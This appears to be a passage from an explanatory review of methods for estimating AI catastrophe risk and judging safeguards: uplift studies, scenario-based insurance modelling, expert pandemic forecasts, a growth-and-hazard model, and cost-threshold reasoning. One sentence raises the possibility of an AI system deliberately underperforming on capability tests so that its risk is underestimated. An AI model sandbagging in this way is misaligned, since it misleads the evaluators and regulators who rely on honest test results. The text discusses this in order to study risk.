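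For similar reasons, many participants doubted that current data justify very detailed models. They worried that added detail would give a false sense of accuracy, and saw more promise in combining several weak sources to get the order of magnitude right. Their reasoning applies most clearly to estimating the size of the risk. An order-of-magnitude estimate may be too rough for choosing a safeguard, since it can fail to distinguish a measure that halves the risk from one that does nothing.

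The workshop report suggests using different models for different questions. A regulator deciding whether an AI system is too dangerous to release needs cautious assumptions and an upper bound on the risk. Someone choosing between safeguards needs a model that correctly describes how each one works, but can tolerate an error in the total risk.

Jackson and colleagues add that agreement on a ranking may matter more than agreement on totals. If two models give different estimates of yearly damage but both rank safeguard A above B and B above C, that is a good reason to start with A. The reason is weaker if neither model includes defenders' responses, because that shared omission could be why A ranks first. A ranking also can't show whether A is worth its cost.

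### Testing parts of a model

Analysts can't wait for a catastrophe to check a model, so the workshop report proposes partial validation, which means testing one component at a time. Researchers already run "uplift studies", which measure how much AI improves people's performance on a task. For example, novices might try to break into a practice network, some with an AI system's help and some without. Analysts can compare the result with the model's estimate for that step before adding the result to the model. Murray and colleagues want to publish their predictions in advance so they can't adjust them afterwards.

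These studies need to be fairly large. If a model predicts that AI raises the success rate from 20% to 30%, researchers need about 290 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The same design can test a safeguard by giving one group an AI system with the safeguard and the other group the same system without it. This would measure the safeguard's effect on one step, but not whether attackers would switch to another AI system.

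Data on real attacks could also be used to test the models. One of the cyber models predicts a large rise in a type of ransom attack once AI can solve every task in BountyBench, a benchmark built from real software flaws. Murray and colleagues think the rise should be big enough for security firms to notice. But attackers, defenders and AI systems all change at once, so it would be hard to tell how much of any change AI had caused. According to the workshop report, attacks carried out without AI are also becoming harder to identify, which makes the baseline harder to estimate.

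Analysts can run some checks without new data. They can vary each input to see whether the order of importance stays the same, or keep a list of assumptions and revise the model when one fails. In a small test of their review process, Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one reviewer checking numbers already in the model. The fault tree experiments suggest that people are much worse at noticing what is missing.

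If testers fail to draw out an AI system's full abilities, or the system deliberately performs badly, every estimate based on its benchmark score will be too low. Murray and colleagues expect that the chance of this would influence the result more than any other parameter, but they haven't yet included it.

### Scenarios that nobody has imagined

A model that estimates risk by multiplying a baseline fails for attacks that have never happened. Murray and colleagues give the example of unskilled hackers attacking a uranium plant. Without AI, the number of such attackers is zero, so multiplying it by any factor still gives zero.

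*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) proposes a way to fill such gaps. One team writes detailed stories of possible catastrophes. Insurance underwriters, working separately, estimate how likely each one is and what it would cost. Decision-makers combine the results, and the process repeats. The aim is to move events from the category of things nobody has imagined to things people have imagined but not yet seen.

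The formal model starts from a standard tool of insurance, the compound Poisson process. The total loss up to time *t* is

*X*(*t*) = *Z*₁ + *Z*₂ + … + *Z*_N(*t*)

where *N*(*t*) is the number of catastrophes so far and each *Z* is the loss from one of them. The expected loss per year is the yearly rate of catastrophes multiplied by the average loss.

Suppose that one kind of AI accident has happened about once every ten years and costs $2 billion each time, so the expected loss is $0.2 billion a year. The writers then imagine a second kind, which the underwriters estimate would happen once every 200 years and cost $100 billion. This adds $0.5 billion a year to the expected loss. An estimate based only on past events would have made a safeguard against the second kind appear worthless. The new estimate still counts the expected loss from events that nobody has imagined as zero.

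In its simplest form, the model assumes that catastrophes arrive at a constant rate, that each loss is an independent draw from the same distribution, and that the size of losses is unrelated to their timing. These assumptions rule out failures that set off other failures, and a danger that grows as AI improves. Carpenter and colleagues also use a broader class of random processes, called Lévy processes, and consider risks that change over time. They show that, under certain assumptions about the cost of producing and assessing scenarios, their procedure gives better estimates than relying on past events. This result applies to the mathematical model, and real underwriters could still misjudge the scenarios.

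The proposal has a precedent in a US law on terrorism insurance, which requires insurers to estimate their losses from hypothetical attacks. One of these is a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta, specified down to the street corner and the wind speed. Insurers only have to estimate what the attack would cost, while the AI proposal also requires a probability, which is harder to estimate.

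Detail makes the cost of an attack easier to estimate but its probability harder. The chance of a bomb at exactly that corner at 11 a.m. on a particular Tuesday is practically zero, so the underwriters have to decide what wider class of attacks the story represents. Vivid stories may also make an event seem more likely, as in the experiments on judgement. Carpenter and colleagues expect detail to make implausible stories seem less likely, because spelling out the steps should expose any weak steps. They recommend keeping the writers and underwriters independent. This would stop the writers from defending their own stories, but vivid stories could still sway the underwriters.

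### Forecasts of a pandemic with and without safeguards

Another approach is to ask experts about the policy effect directly, without building a model. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 people with good forecasting records, about the yearly chance of a human-caused pandemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The experts' median answers were:

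| Condition | Yearly chance |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving | 1.5% |
| AI does so, but with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards were mandatory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material, and controls on AI models that included protection against attempts to bypass their restrictions. If the yearly chances stayed constant, the risk over ten years would be about 14% without the safeguards and 4% with them.

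These figures rest on judgement, since no pandemic caused with AI's help has been recorded. Most of the experts thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had apparently done so by April 2025, according to tests run for the study. Misjudging when AI would pass a test is a reason for caution about forecasts that depend on what AI can do, though it doesn't prove that the experts misjudged the consequences.

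Comparing medians can also give a misleading picture of how much experts expect the safeguards to help. Suppose three experts expect safeguards to lower the risk from 1.5% to 0.2%, from 0.5% to 0.4%, and from 3% to 2.9%. The median falls from 1.5% to 0.4%, a drop of 1.1 percentage points, but two of the three experts expect a drop of only 0.1 points. A study of safeguards should therefore report the change that each expert expects.

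A direct forecast can draw on knowledge that no model contains. But its reasoning is hidden, so a policymaker can't tell whether the experts assumed that every supplier would obey the screening rule, or what they thought would happen if someone released a capable AI model without restrictions. A government that introduced weaker screening than the experts assumed couldn't work out how much of the benefit to expect.

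### One hazard rate and the speed of progress

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, the economists Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell use a much coarser model to ask whether faster technological progress makes human extinction, or a similarly final disaster, more likely. The model has a single hazard rate, which depends on the level of technology and on how much society spends on safety. They find that faster progress usually lowers the total risk, because society spends less time at each dangerous level of technology and because people value extra consumption less as they become richer, so they are willing to give up more of it for safety.

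The first reason depends on how the yearly risk responds to speed. Suppose a dangerous stage of technology would last 50 years at the present pace, with a 0.2% risk of catastrophe each year. Doubling the pace halves the stage to 25 years:

| | Yearly risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Present pace, 50 years | 0.2% | 9.5% |
| Double pace, yearly risk unchanged | 0.2% | 4.9% |
| Double pace, yearly risk doubles | 0.4% | 9.5% |
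| Double pace, yearly risk quadruples | 0.8% | 18.2% |

The effect of doubling the speed of technological progress depends on where the danger comes from. If it comes from having a technology, such as a stock of weapons, the yearly risk may not change, and faster progress lowers the total risk by shortening the dangerous period. If it comes from introducing new technologies, each with its own chance of disaster, the yearly risk doubles but the total risk stays the same. If people also make more mistakes when they hurry, the total risk rises. Aschenbrenner and Trammell acknowledge that faster progress could raise the total risk if it adds enough danger directly or if policy fails badly enough.

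The second reason assumes that money can buy safety quickly. If safety research on AI takes years that money can't shorten, faster progress leaves less time for it. The single rate also combines AI with every other danger. Faster progress might shorten how long engineered pandemics are a threat but also bring forward AI systems that nobody can control. Advice that is right for technology in general could therefore be wrong for AI.

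### Whether the numbers should inform policy

In a 2024 essay, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. Forecasters usually rely on the record of similar events or on a tested theory. Neither exists for AI extinction, so they have to use personal judgement, and a good record on ordinary questions is little evidence of skill with extremely rare events. The estimates also differ widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among people with strong forecasting records.

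Narayanan and Kapoor favoured government policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. Their argument is strongest for extinction and weaker for cyberattacks, where some of the quantities can be measured.

One reason to use numbers is that vague predictions are harder to correct. Murray and colleagues argue that if a model predicts AI will increase damage tenfold and nothing changes, its builders have to revise it, whereas a prediction of a "significant" increase could fit almost any outcome. Experts can also use numbers to see where they disagree. And a government that rejects every estimate still has to decide how much to spend on safeguards, and it needs some view of the risk to do so.

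Governments can set some rules without basing them on a probability. Touzet and colleagues found that all five fields they studied, including aviation, finance and nuclear power, combine firm requirements against unacceptable events with probabilities for the remaining risks. They recommend the same for AI, but note that firm guarantees are hard to give for systems that their own developers don't fully understand.

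A government can also use a probability without trusting any single estimate, by calculating how large the risk must be for a policy to be worthwhile. If a safeguard costs *C* a year and removes a fraction *e* of the risk of a catastrophe that would cost *D*, it is worthwhile when the yearly risk is above

*C* / (*e* × *D*)

A safeguard that costs $1 billion a year and halves the risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe is worth its cost if the yearly risk is above 0.2%. If every credible estimate of the risk is above 0.2%, the government can go ahead without settling which is right. But the result depends just as much on how far the safeguard reduces the risk. If it removes only a tenth of the risk, the threshold rises to 1%, and some of the estimates may be above it and others below.
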